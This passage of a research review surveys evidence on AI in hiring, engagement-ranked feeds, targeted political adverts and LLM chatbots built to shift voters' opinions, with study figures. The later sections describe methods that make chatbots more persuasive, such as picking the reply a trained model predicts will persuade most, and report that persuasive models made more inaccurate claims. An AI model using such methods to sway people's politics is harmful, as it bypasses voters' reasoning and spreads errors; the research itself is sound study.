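Professionals with money at stake followed AI much less closely. In 2023, Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants. The HR professionals were hiring people to add up numbers, and earned more if the person they chose had got more sums right. One group had help from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, a second used an AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans, and a third had no AI.

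Even when an AI clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. Yet the biased AI still affected whom they chose. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the AI that ignored gender, this preference disappeared. With the biased AI, they favoured men, although the researchers had warned its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

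The professionals overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, such as Germans' preference for German applicants. Frequent overriding is therefore poor evidence that reviewers are correcting the AI's mistakes.

Kaya and Bogers found better results among recruiters doing their normal work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. They analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. An AI system listed 100 candidates for each vacancy. The recruiter could look through the list or ignore it before searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The table shows women's chances of selection relative to men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances.

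| Candidates | Ratio of women's chances to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who ignored the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the list | 0.85 |
| – chosen from the list | 0.79 |
| – found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters who looked at the list contacted a more balanced group (a ratio of 0.85) than those who ignored it (0.81). This doesn't show that the AI helped, because recruiters chose when to look and may have done so for different kinds of jobs. The comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing. Where recruiters checked the list, its top candidates had a ratio of 0.71 and the people they chose from it had a ratio of 0.79, so their review corrected part of the imbalance. The study doesn't show whether they also chose better candidates, because Jobindex doesn't know whom employers hired.

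AI scores can also reduce recruiters' bias. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, studied recruitment for technology jobs. According to Monash University's *How artificial intelligence is unmasking bias throughout the recruitment process*, the 500 recruiters in one experiment scored women lower than men when they knew applicants' gender, but the gap disappeared when they also saw an AI score. Anchoring on the score helped women here because it countered the recruiters' own bias.

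AI can also improve decisions by giving reviewers new information. *Better Together* (2025) reports that finalists chosen using reports from AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from CVs. But a human interview would also reveal things a CV doesn't, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the AI.

The conditions for review varied widely between these studies. Jobindex recruiters looked at an average of 106 CVs per vacancy, could not see names or gender, and could search for people the AI had missed. Wilson and colleagues' participants had four minutes to review five CVs, with race clearly indicated. No experiment has isolated which of these differences matters most, but access to the other candidates must matter when the AI leaves good people out. The haulage firm's recruiter can reject a high scorer among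 her 25 applications, but she never opens the CV of the applicant in 27th place, so she can't rescue that applicant when the software has misread it.

### How applicants adapt to AI assessment

Applicants often have to guess what the software rewards. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, most of them online. In one, people rated from 1 to 7 how analytically they approached tasks. The average was 5.42 among those who expected no assessment, 5.60 among those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 among those who expected AI.

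The researchers attribute the difference to a belief that AI values analysis over intuition. They tested this by having people rank four analytical and four intuitive traits by how well each described them, for a real chance to join a research pool. The ranks of the analytical traits were added up, so scores ran from 10 for the most analytical self-description to 26 for the least. The median was 20 with a human assessor and 18 with an algorithm. When people first had to think of reasons their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, the median returned to 20.

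Human review weakened the effect but did not remove it. In another experiment, the median was again 20 when a human assessed people and 18 when AI did. It was 19 when AI assessed them first and a human made the final decision.

Even small changes in how applicants describe themselves can affect who gets through. Goergen and colleagues calculated that if an employer accepted only people who rated themselves above 6 for analytical thinking, 27% of participants would pass under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Some of them would probably have moved above 6 anyway, since people's answers vary from day to day, and few employers would hire on a self-rating alone. In a study of real applicants, freelancers applying for an event-planning job also described themselves as more analytical when the advert mentioned AI assessment (4.41 against 4.02), but this evidence is weaker because the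 researchers could not guarantee random assignment.

Telling people that AI will assess them can also change who applies. Monash University reports that women were more likely to complete an application when they knew AI would be involved, while men were less likely to apply. Survey evidence from Avery and colleagues suggests that women expected less bias from AI than from people.

### Interviews with an AI

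Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested AI interviews on people applying for real customer service jobs in the Philippines. From March to June 2025, the recruitment company PSG Global Solutions randomly divided 67,056 applications into three groups. Applicants in one group spoke to a human recruiter, those in another spoke to an AI by phone, and the rest could choose. The AI told applicants that it was an AI and that a human would make the hiring decision. Recruiters then reviewed each interview and the results of a language and analytical test, and decided whether to offer a job.

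| Share of all applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Led to a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Led to the applicant starting work | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Led to a job lasting at least a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI raised the share of applicants who got an offer by about one percentage point (95% interval roughly 0.5 to 1.6), a relative increase of 12%. In the paper, people in the AI group who accepted an offer were 6% more likely to stay for a month, a figure that includes people who never started. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* applies the 6% only to people who started work, but about 82% of those in each group stayed for a month. The AI group therefore produced more workers, but they did not stay longer. A later version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) adds that the people hired were no less productive.

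The AI covered at least ten topics in 50% of its interviews, compared with 25% for human recruiters, who more often ended an interview early because the applicant didn't meet a requirement. Recruiters scored the AI's interviews slightly higher, but relied less on those scores and more on the language test when deciding whom to hire. Recruiters in the human group judged interviews they had conducted themselves, while those in the AI group judged interviews they had only read or heard, so some of the extra offers may have come from this difference and not from the AI's questions.

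Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% chose the AI, probably in large part because it could interview them immediately. The way the company offered the choice may also have helped, since the AI phoned undecided applicants, explained how it worked and asked them to choose. Applicants who chose the AI had somewhat lower test scores than those who chose a human. In the AI group, 5% of interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% had technical failures.

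Applicants who answered a survey found AI interviews less natural than human ones but equally fair. In the AI group, 3.3% reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% in the human group, though only 14% of those invited completed the survey. Jabarian, who became an unpaid adviser to PSG after the study, cautions that AI interviewers are currently best suited to high-volume jobs with structured interviews.

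### Adapting to a machine or to a person

Applicants also adapt to human assessors. In Goergen and colleagues' experiment, people described themselves as more analytical when they expected a human to assess them, and even more so when they expected AI. A payroll applicant who stresses her accuracy is choosing which true things to mention, and she would probably stand by that choice whoever reads her application.

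However, an applicant usually has fewer clues about which qualities matter when software assesses her. If a human interviewer keeps asking about angry drivers whose pay is late, she can mention that she is good at calming people down. On a form scored by an algorithm, she may leave this out because she assumes the algorithm only uses numbers. An AI interviewer can also ask follow-up questions, so the difference is greatest for forms, CVs and games.

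A shared belief about AI can also push many applicants in the same direction. Human interviewers have different tastes, so someone who seems too intuitive to one may appeal to another. If most people think that every AI favours analytical candidates, many will present themselves as analytical, and employers will find it harder to tell who really is. Emanuel de Bellis, one of the researchers, says in University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* that "our humanity is lost" when people become what they think AI favours. A shift of a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale is weak evidence for so strong a claim, and the experiments measured how people described themselves, not whether they changed.

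The threat to autonomy is greater when an applicant has no good alternative. Someone who exaggerates for one employer can be more candid with the next. But if she expects the same kind of software everywhere, she may feel that she has to misrepresent herself to get any job, and wish she didn't have to. Employers could tell her what the software assesses so that she doesn't have to guess, but this would also show her more precisely what to exaggerate.

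## Social media feeds and targeted political adverts

A job applicant usually knows that somebody is assessing her, but a voter scrolling through social media may not realise that the order of the posts could affect her politics, or that a campaign chose her to see its advert about hospital waiting times.

### Experiments that change the feed

An engagement-ranked feed first shows the posts that the platform predicts a user will like, share or comment on, much as a shop's recommender system first shows the products a customer is likely to buy. The feed promotes whatever gets a reaction, from holiday photos to political insults.

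During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tested the effect of removing this ranking. They moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, and compared them with users who kept the normal feed (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). Over three months, people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends. Their political knowledge, views on issues and affective polarisation (hostility towards the other party compared with warmth towards one's own) did not change significantly.

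Related experiments changed other parts of the Facebook feed for three months, with similar results. One, with 23,000 users, removed reshared posts (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Users saw much less political news and knew less about current events, but their polarisation did not change significantly (CITAP, *The 2020 election on Facebook*). Another experiment cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, again without changing attitudes (Niskanen Center, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*).

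Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that a chronological feed was a poor alternative to test, because it removes the useful effects of ranking along with the harmful ones. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) instead kept X's ranking and changed how much hostile political content people saw. In the summer of 2024, they had 1,256 American X users install a browser extension that rearranged their feeds as they loaded. An LLM checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that had at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

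After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving posts flagged as hostile far down the feed for some people and adding extra hostile posts for others. Each group had its own control group. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1), and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (0.2 to 4.8). The researchers equate each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. Both intervals come close to zero, and the final survey took place the day after the experiment, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effects lasted. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were scrolling, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

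Most participants (74%) said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X. Piccardi and colleagues suggest that a platform could reduce hostile content with little effect on its business, because sharing and other activity did not change significantly. But people who saw extra hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in their control group. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, it would matter a great deal to a platform.

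In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking algorithm. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

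| After seven weeks | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

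Switching the algorithm on moved these figures by about 4 to 7 percentage points, while switching it off moved them by no more than 1. People who switched it on also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. The true effects could be much smaller or larger, since the 95% interval for the Trump question runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. Neither switch significantly affected which party people identified with or affective polarisation.

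The algorithm showed users more popular posts, with an average of 13,212 likes compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. It also raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% to 17.1% and of liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3% of the feed, and posts from political activists took up some of that space.

These results do not show that personal data caused the change in opinions. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents, so at least some of the effect may come from showing everyone more conservative posts. The change in opinions was concentrated among Republicans and independents, who were probably more receptive to those posts. Piccardi and colleagues' extension also applied the same rule to every user in a group. Both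 experiments show that a ranking can affect political attitudes, but neither compares a personalised ranking with an otherwise similar one that ignores personal data.

### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation may be that switching off an algorithmic feed does not undo its earlier effects. Suppose the algorithm shows a voter a post by an activist she has never heard of, and she follows him. If she later switches to the chronological feed, she will still see his posts, because that feed shows posts from everyone she follows.

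Gauthier and colleagues found evidence of this process. After people had spent seven weeks with the algorithm on, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched to it. In the 2020 Meta experiment, researchers only switched the algorithm off, and many participants had already used it for years. The researchers could therefore have found no effect even if the algorithm had influenced participants' opinions earlier.

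This explanation is plausible but not certain. The researchers did not randomise which feed people used before the experiment, and those who had chosen the chronological one were older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but people who seek out a setting may also differ in ways no survey recorded. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that switches the algorithm on for Facebook users who are not used to it.

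The studies also measured different things. Feelings about a party tend to be stable, while many people have no firm opinion about a recent court case or a foreign leader. This could explain why X's algorithm changed views on Trump's investigations but not affective polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues did change feelings about the other party, but they selected posts based on hostility, whereas X's algorithm selects them for engagement.

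The platform and the period matter too. Many people use X to follow politics, and its owner can change how it ranks posts at any time. The Meta experiments took place during one of the most heavily covered elections in American history, when most voters had already made up their minds and were hearing about the candidates from many sources. Even people who left Facebook changed little. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* reports that closing an account for the six weeks before the vote reduced political participation, mostly online. Leaving Facebook may also have reduced votes for Trump, but this result did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance.

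### Removing political adverts

Campaigns can pay to put their messages into a feed regardless of how the platform ranks other content. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) tested the combined effect of these adverts in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. For the six weeks before the 2020 election, Meta removed all political adverts from the feeds of randomly chosen participants and replaced them with other adverts. The study included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users.

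The adverts had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation, trust in the election, donations, turnout or opinions of the candidates. The intervals rule out any effect on political knowledge larger than 0.043 standard deviations. For comparison, graduates in the study scored 0.67 standard deviations higher than non-graduates.

One reason is that most of the adverts were not designed to change anyone's mind. Of the presidential adverts that Facebook users saw, 46% were meant to raise donations and only 26% to persuade. Each party's adverts went mainly to its own supporters, and undecided voters saw fewer political adverts than people who had already decided.

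For some Facebook users, Allcott and colleagues removed only the "list-targeted" adverts, which campaigns aim using their own data, for example by uploading a list of supporters or asking Facebook to find similar people. This cut the average from 23 political adverts a week to 10, again with no detectable effect. It is the closest thing to a test of data-driven targeting in a real national election, but it compares targeted adverts with fewer political adverts, not with the same adverts sent to everybody.

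A campaign could sensibly buy adverts whose effect is too small for a very large experiment to detect, so the results do not show that the money was wasted. Among people who identified with or leaned towards a party, Facebook adverts gained that party's candidate an estimated 2 net votes per 100 people, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. (Someone who switches from one candidate to the other counts as two net votes.) The adverts were so cheap that the upper end of the interval is equivalent to 30 net votes per $1,000, compared with about six for television adverts in an earlier study.

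*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reports on a single campaign that aimed to persuade voters. Over eight months in 2020, the left-leaning organisation Acronym spent $8.9 million on social media adverts against Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely contested states. It concentrated on voters whose support for Trump was uncertain and who paid little attention to politics. About 1.7 million of them were eligible to see the adverts, and saw an average of 754 each. Another 288,000 formed the control group.

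Official records showed no effect on overall turnout, with an estimate of −0.06 percentage points and an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. But the campaign seems to have changed who voted. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. This 0.7-point difference was barely statistically significant.

Suppose a state has 100,000 people in each of these groups and they all vote as they lean. The adverts would bring out 400 more Biden voters and keep 300 Trump voters at home, shifting the margin by 700 votes towards Biden. That could decide a very close election but not most others. The researchers could not observe whom people voted for, so the adverts may also have changed some votes without affecting turnout. They consider it implausible that the $150,000 Russia spent on Facebook adverts in 2016 affected the result through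 turnout.

Getting people to register to vote may be just as hard. *Null effects of social media ads on voter registration* (Unan et al., 2024) reports three randomised trials in Britain in which digital adverts reached many people but did not raise registration among the groups they were meant to help.

Studies without random assignment can seem more alarming. On Wisconsin, a University of Wisconsin magazine, reported that people who saw Facebook messages discouraging them from voting in 2016 were 1.9% less likely to vote than people who did not see them. But whoever paid for the messages may have aimed them at people who were already unlikely to vote. The same problem arises when comparing shoppers who use a chatbot with those who don't.

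### When targeting beats a single message

Targeting can help only if different messages work best on different people. Suppose a campaign has two messages about a new tax, and its audience is half young and half old. The table shows how many percentage points each message adds to support for the tax.

| Message | Young voters | Old voters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
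| B for everyone | 1 | 3 | 2.0 |
| A for the young, B for the old | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |

If the campaign can send only one message, it should choose A, which gains 2.5 points on average. Targeting gains 3.5 points, so personalisation adds 1 point, or 40%, to the gain from the best single message.

Now suppose B moves the young by 1 point and the old by half a point. Message A then persuades both groups at least as well as B, so targeting adds nothing, even though young and old voters react very differently to A. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) note in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* that this may be the usual situation, since much research finds that political messages move different groups in broadly similar ways.

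The campaign also has to know who is young. If it labels a share p of each group correctly, young voters move by an average of 4p + 1(1 − p) points and old voters by 3p + 1(1 − p), which averages 1 + 2.5p across both groups. Targeting therefore beats sending A to everyone only if more than 60% of the labels are right. Voters are easy to label by age, which campaigns can often find in voter records, but much harder to label by personality.

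Campaigns can test several messages to find a single strong one. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 adverts on more than 500,000 people. Targeting may add less when a campaign has already found a strong message this way.

### Measured gains from targeting

In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) found that microtargeting can make political adverts substantially more persuasive. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* (2023), they first showed different video adverts to more than 23,000 people and recorded how each advert affected support for an immigration bill or a universal basic income. They used these results to train a model to predict which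 advert would work best on whom. In a second experiment with over 5,000 people, some saw the advert the model chose for them, some the best advert overall and others one chosen at random.

Choosing an advert according to a single trait, such as party, could be 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best advert. Using more traits, up to four, added nothing, probably because splitting the audience further leaves fewer people in each group, and so less evidence about what works on each group. The gain varied between the two policies, and it was smaller in another experiment based on a less common kind of campaign.

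David Rand, one of the researchers, points out that political campaigns rarely learn whether an advert changed someone's vote, so they have trouble improving their targeting. A company that sells gadgets on Facebook finds out who bought one and can use that information to keep improving.

Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write the messages instead. In 2023, they randomly assigned 8,587 Americans to read no message, a generic argument of about 200 words, an argument tailored to their own traits, or one tailored to traits they did not have. The tailored messages used between one and nine traits, such as age, religion and party. The table shows how much each kind of message changed support compared with no message.

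| Issue | Generic | Tailored | Tailored to the wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 points | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, though the difference could easily be chance. Using more traits made no significant difference either. GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes, or the same argument may have been the strongest for most people. *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) stresses that the study does not show that personalisation cannot work. The study used one model, which is old by 2026 standards, and one way of prompting it.

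The two studies' findings can be reconciled because they relied on different information. Tappin and colleagues' model used data on how thousands of people had reacted to each advert, whereas GPT-4 had only a list of traits from which to predict what would appeal. A campaign may therefore gain more from testing messages on broad groups than from giving an LLM a detailed profile of every voter.

Evidence for matching political adverts to personality is weaker because it comes mainly from people's ratings of adverts. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024), about 2,850 people in Britain each rated the persuasiveness of ten adverts from 1 to 5. They gave slightly higher ratings to real Facebook adverts that matched their openness to experience. The effect was smaller for adverts that ChatGPT had rewritten to suit people high or low in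 openness, and was not statistically significant for those rewritten by the older GPT-3.

The researchers calculate that better matching could persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000, which would be enough to decide many elections. But they count someone as persuaded if her rating of an advert passes the middle of the scale, even if her opinion hasn't changed. They defend the use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which rated persuasiveness correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. That supports using ratings to compare adverts, but not to estimate how many votes they would change.

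Simchon and colleagues also cite research in favour of tailoring, including a review of 702 experimental tests that found a modest average benefit from matching messages to people's motives. Newer political tests are still mixed. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), matched adverts again seemed more persuasive to readers, even with a warning. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, which measured attitudes directly, found that most of its AI-written messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but that tailored ones were not demonstrably more persuasive than a single generic message. (A chatbot that can answer a voter's objections may work differently from a fixed message.)

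### What Cambridge Analytica claimed

The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica described targeting as far more effective than any of these experiments suggest. Around 2016, its chief executive, Alexander Nix, claimed that it had moved voters from one candidate to another by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. The company worked on Trump's 2016 campaign, and Hackenburg and Margetts write that it used Facebook data from 50 million voters. It closed in 2018, after several countries had opened investigations.

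A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2019 that relentless targeting which plays "to the fears and the prejudices of people" was more invasive than obviously false information and contributed to a democratic crisis. The committee was judging how campaigns should treat voters, not estimating how many votes Cambridge Analytica changed. Simchon and colleagues, who regard microtargeting as a serious danger, think that the company's claims were probably exaggerated and that its real effect is hard to establish.

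To do what Nix claimed, the company would have had to infer voters' personalities, write adverts that suited them and change votes as a result. Inferring personality is possible to some extent. In one study, software given 300 of a person's Facebook likes judged her personality more accurately than her spouse did. But such inferences typically place at most about 63% of people in the correct half of the population for a trait. If the campaign in the earlier example divided voters by personality with that accuracy, instead of by age, targeting would raise the average effect from 2.5 points to less than 2.6.

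The evidence is weakest for the last step, changing how people vote. Experiments with personality-matched political adverts have mostly measured how people rated the adverts, and removing all political adverts from Facebook in 2020 had no detectable effect on votes. Cambridge Analytica may still have changed some votes in 2016, when opinions of Trump were less settled, but there appears to be no randomised test of its adverts. To swing many voters, they would have needed much larger effects than researchers have since found.

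People can object to what the company did even if the attempt failed. Someone who searches a voter's data for fears to exploit is trying to bypass her reasoning, which is a process harm in Akbulut and colleagues' terms.

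## Chatbots that try to persuade voters

Unlike an advert, a chatbot can ask a voter what she doubts about a claim, such as one on hospital waiting times, and reply within seconds. Several large experiments have measured how much such conversations change people's political views, and campaigns have begun to use chatbots in this way.

### Conversations about candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports chatbot experiments conducted before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot randomly assigned to promote one of them, and then rated their preference again. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the chatbots were instructed to be respectful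 and factual, and participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

| Election | Candidates | Gap between the two groups afterwards | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris, Trump | 2.9 points | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canada | Carney, Poilievre | 10.0 points | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski, Nawrocki | 9.9 points | 6.7 to 13.2 |

The gap is between people who talked to opposing chatbots, not between people who did and didn't talk to one. If both chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 1.4 points in the United States and 5 points in the other countries. For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising on vote choices at less than one percentage point.

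The American effect was probably smaller because most voters already had firm opinions of Donald Trump. The same researchers found a much larger gap of 22.7 points among 193 people in Massachusetts who had no strong views on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs.

In Canada and Poland, some participants talked to chatbots instructed to avoid facts and evidence. This reduced the gap from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. With another Polish version, which did not personalise its arguments, the gap was 8.4 points. The 1.6-point difference from the standard version could easily be due to chance, but the interval is too wide to rule out a substantial benefit from personalisation.

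Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later. They checked whether the people who had moved most during the conversation were still furthest from where they started, and estimated from this that about a third of the original change remained. This method has more statistical power than simply comparing the two groups again, but it isn't fully protected by random assignment. In the simple comparison, the gap in candidate preference was about a quarter of its original size and no longer statistically significant.

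### What makes a political chatbot persuasive

A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), tested which features of a chatbot make it most persuasive. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 LLMs. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The table shows how many points various changes added to the persuasive effect.

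| Change | Effect before the change | Added by the change |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message from it | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
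| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (leading models) | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Giving the model personal data | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a huge body of text. The researchers also did their own post-training, using more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the second model rated highest. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a campaign doesn't need access to the most powerful models.

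The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. Two techniques that human canvassers use, appealing to listeners' moral values and drawing out their experiences, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. These techniques may work better when a person uses them.

Some of a chatbot's advantage over a fixed message may come from how much it can say, rather than from its ability to respond. A chatbot can make many more points in nine minutes than a 200-word message can contain. An earlier, smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic one.

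Hackenburg and colleagues personalised the conversations in three ways. They gave some models the person's initial rating and the reasons for it. They trained others on conversations labelled with people's views and nine further details, such as age and party. They also used these details to train the model that chose between replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

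However, a chatbot without a profile can still respond to what a person tells it. If a voter writes that her mother waited two years for a hip operation, any competent LLM will refer to that in its reply. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a profile adds to a conversation that already adapts to her. As with the shopping chatbots, the experiments don't show how large an effect this adaptation has.

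### Why personal data helped in a debate

An earlier experiment seemed to show that personal data matters much more. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

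When GPT-4 had personal data about the people it debated, their odds of agreeing more with it were 81% higher than if they had debated a human without such data. When GPT-4 had no personal data, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Having the same data did not make human debaters detectably more persuasive.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 81% increase in the odds doesn't mean that 81% more people changed their minds. If 30% of people ended up agreeing with a human opponent, about 34% would agree with GPT-4 when it had no personal data about them and about 44% when it did.

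The difference between the two versions of GPT-4 only just reached statistical significance (*P* = 0.04), so the benefit of personal data could plausibly range from almost nothing to more than doubling the odds. With only 150 debates per version, the experiment could not measure the benefit precisely.

The short format may also have made personal data more useful. The instructions limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences in each of three rounds, so it could make few points and the choice of points mattered more. A chatbot that can make twenty points in a conversation is likely to include one that appeals to the reader even without personal data. The researchers found no meaningful difference in GPT-4's writing style, so they suggested that personal data affected which issues it raised, which fits this explanation. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether a profile helps a chatbot more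 when it has to be brief.

Participants in the debates were also defending a side, and most groups became more convinced of the side they had argued for. The exception was the group that debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data. Tailored arguments may be better at preventing this reaction than at persuading someone in an ordinary conversation.

The estimate from the *Science* study deserves more weight, because it is based on a far larger sample, many models and several kinds of personalisation. Personal data seems to make political chatbots slightly more persuasive, and possibly much more persuasive in short exchanges.

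### Chatbots against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with professional and competitive persuaders. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the ten policy issues. The debaters had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research time and the chance to win up to £1,000. Other persuaders included ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

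As before, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Persuasive effect | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

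The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness could be due to chance.

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

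This suggests that the AI won by supplying more information, not by choosing better arguments or understanding people better. Length and speed changed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Typing also slowed the debaters. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, they could have said nearly 240 words in 95 seconds, so the result may not hold for a spoken debate.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the earlier *Science* study, about 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A single conversation long before an election may therefore have little influence on the vote, but one in the last week could matter more.

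### More claims and more errors

Across the conditions in the *Science* study, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is a correlation, but the instruction to use facts and the method of choosing between replies each increased both the number of claims and the effect on opinions.

Most of the claims were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had an LLM with web search score their accuracy from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50. Its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of the claims. But the most persuasive models became less accurate when instructed to use facts. For the newer GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

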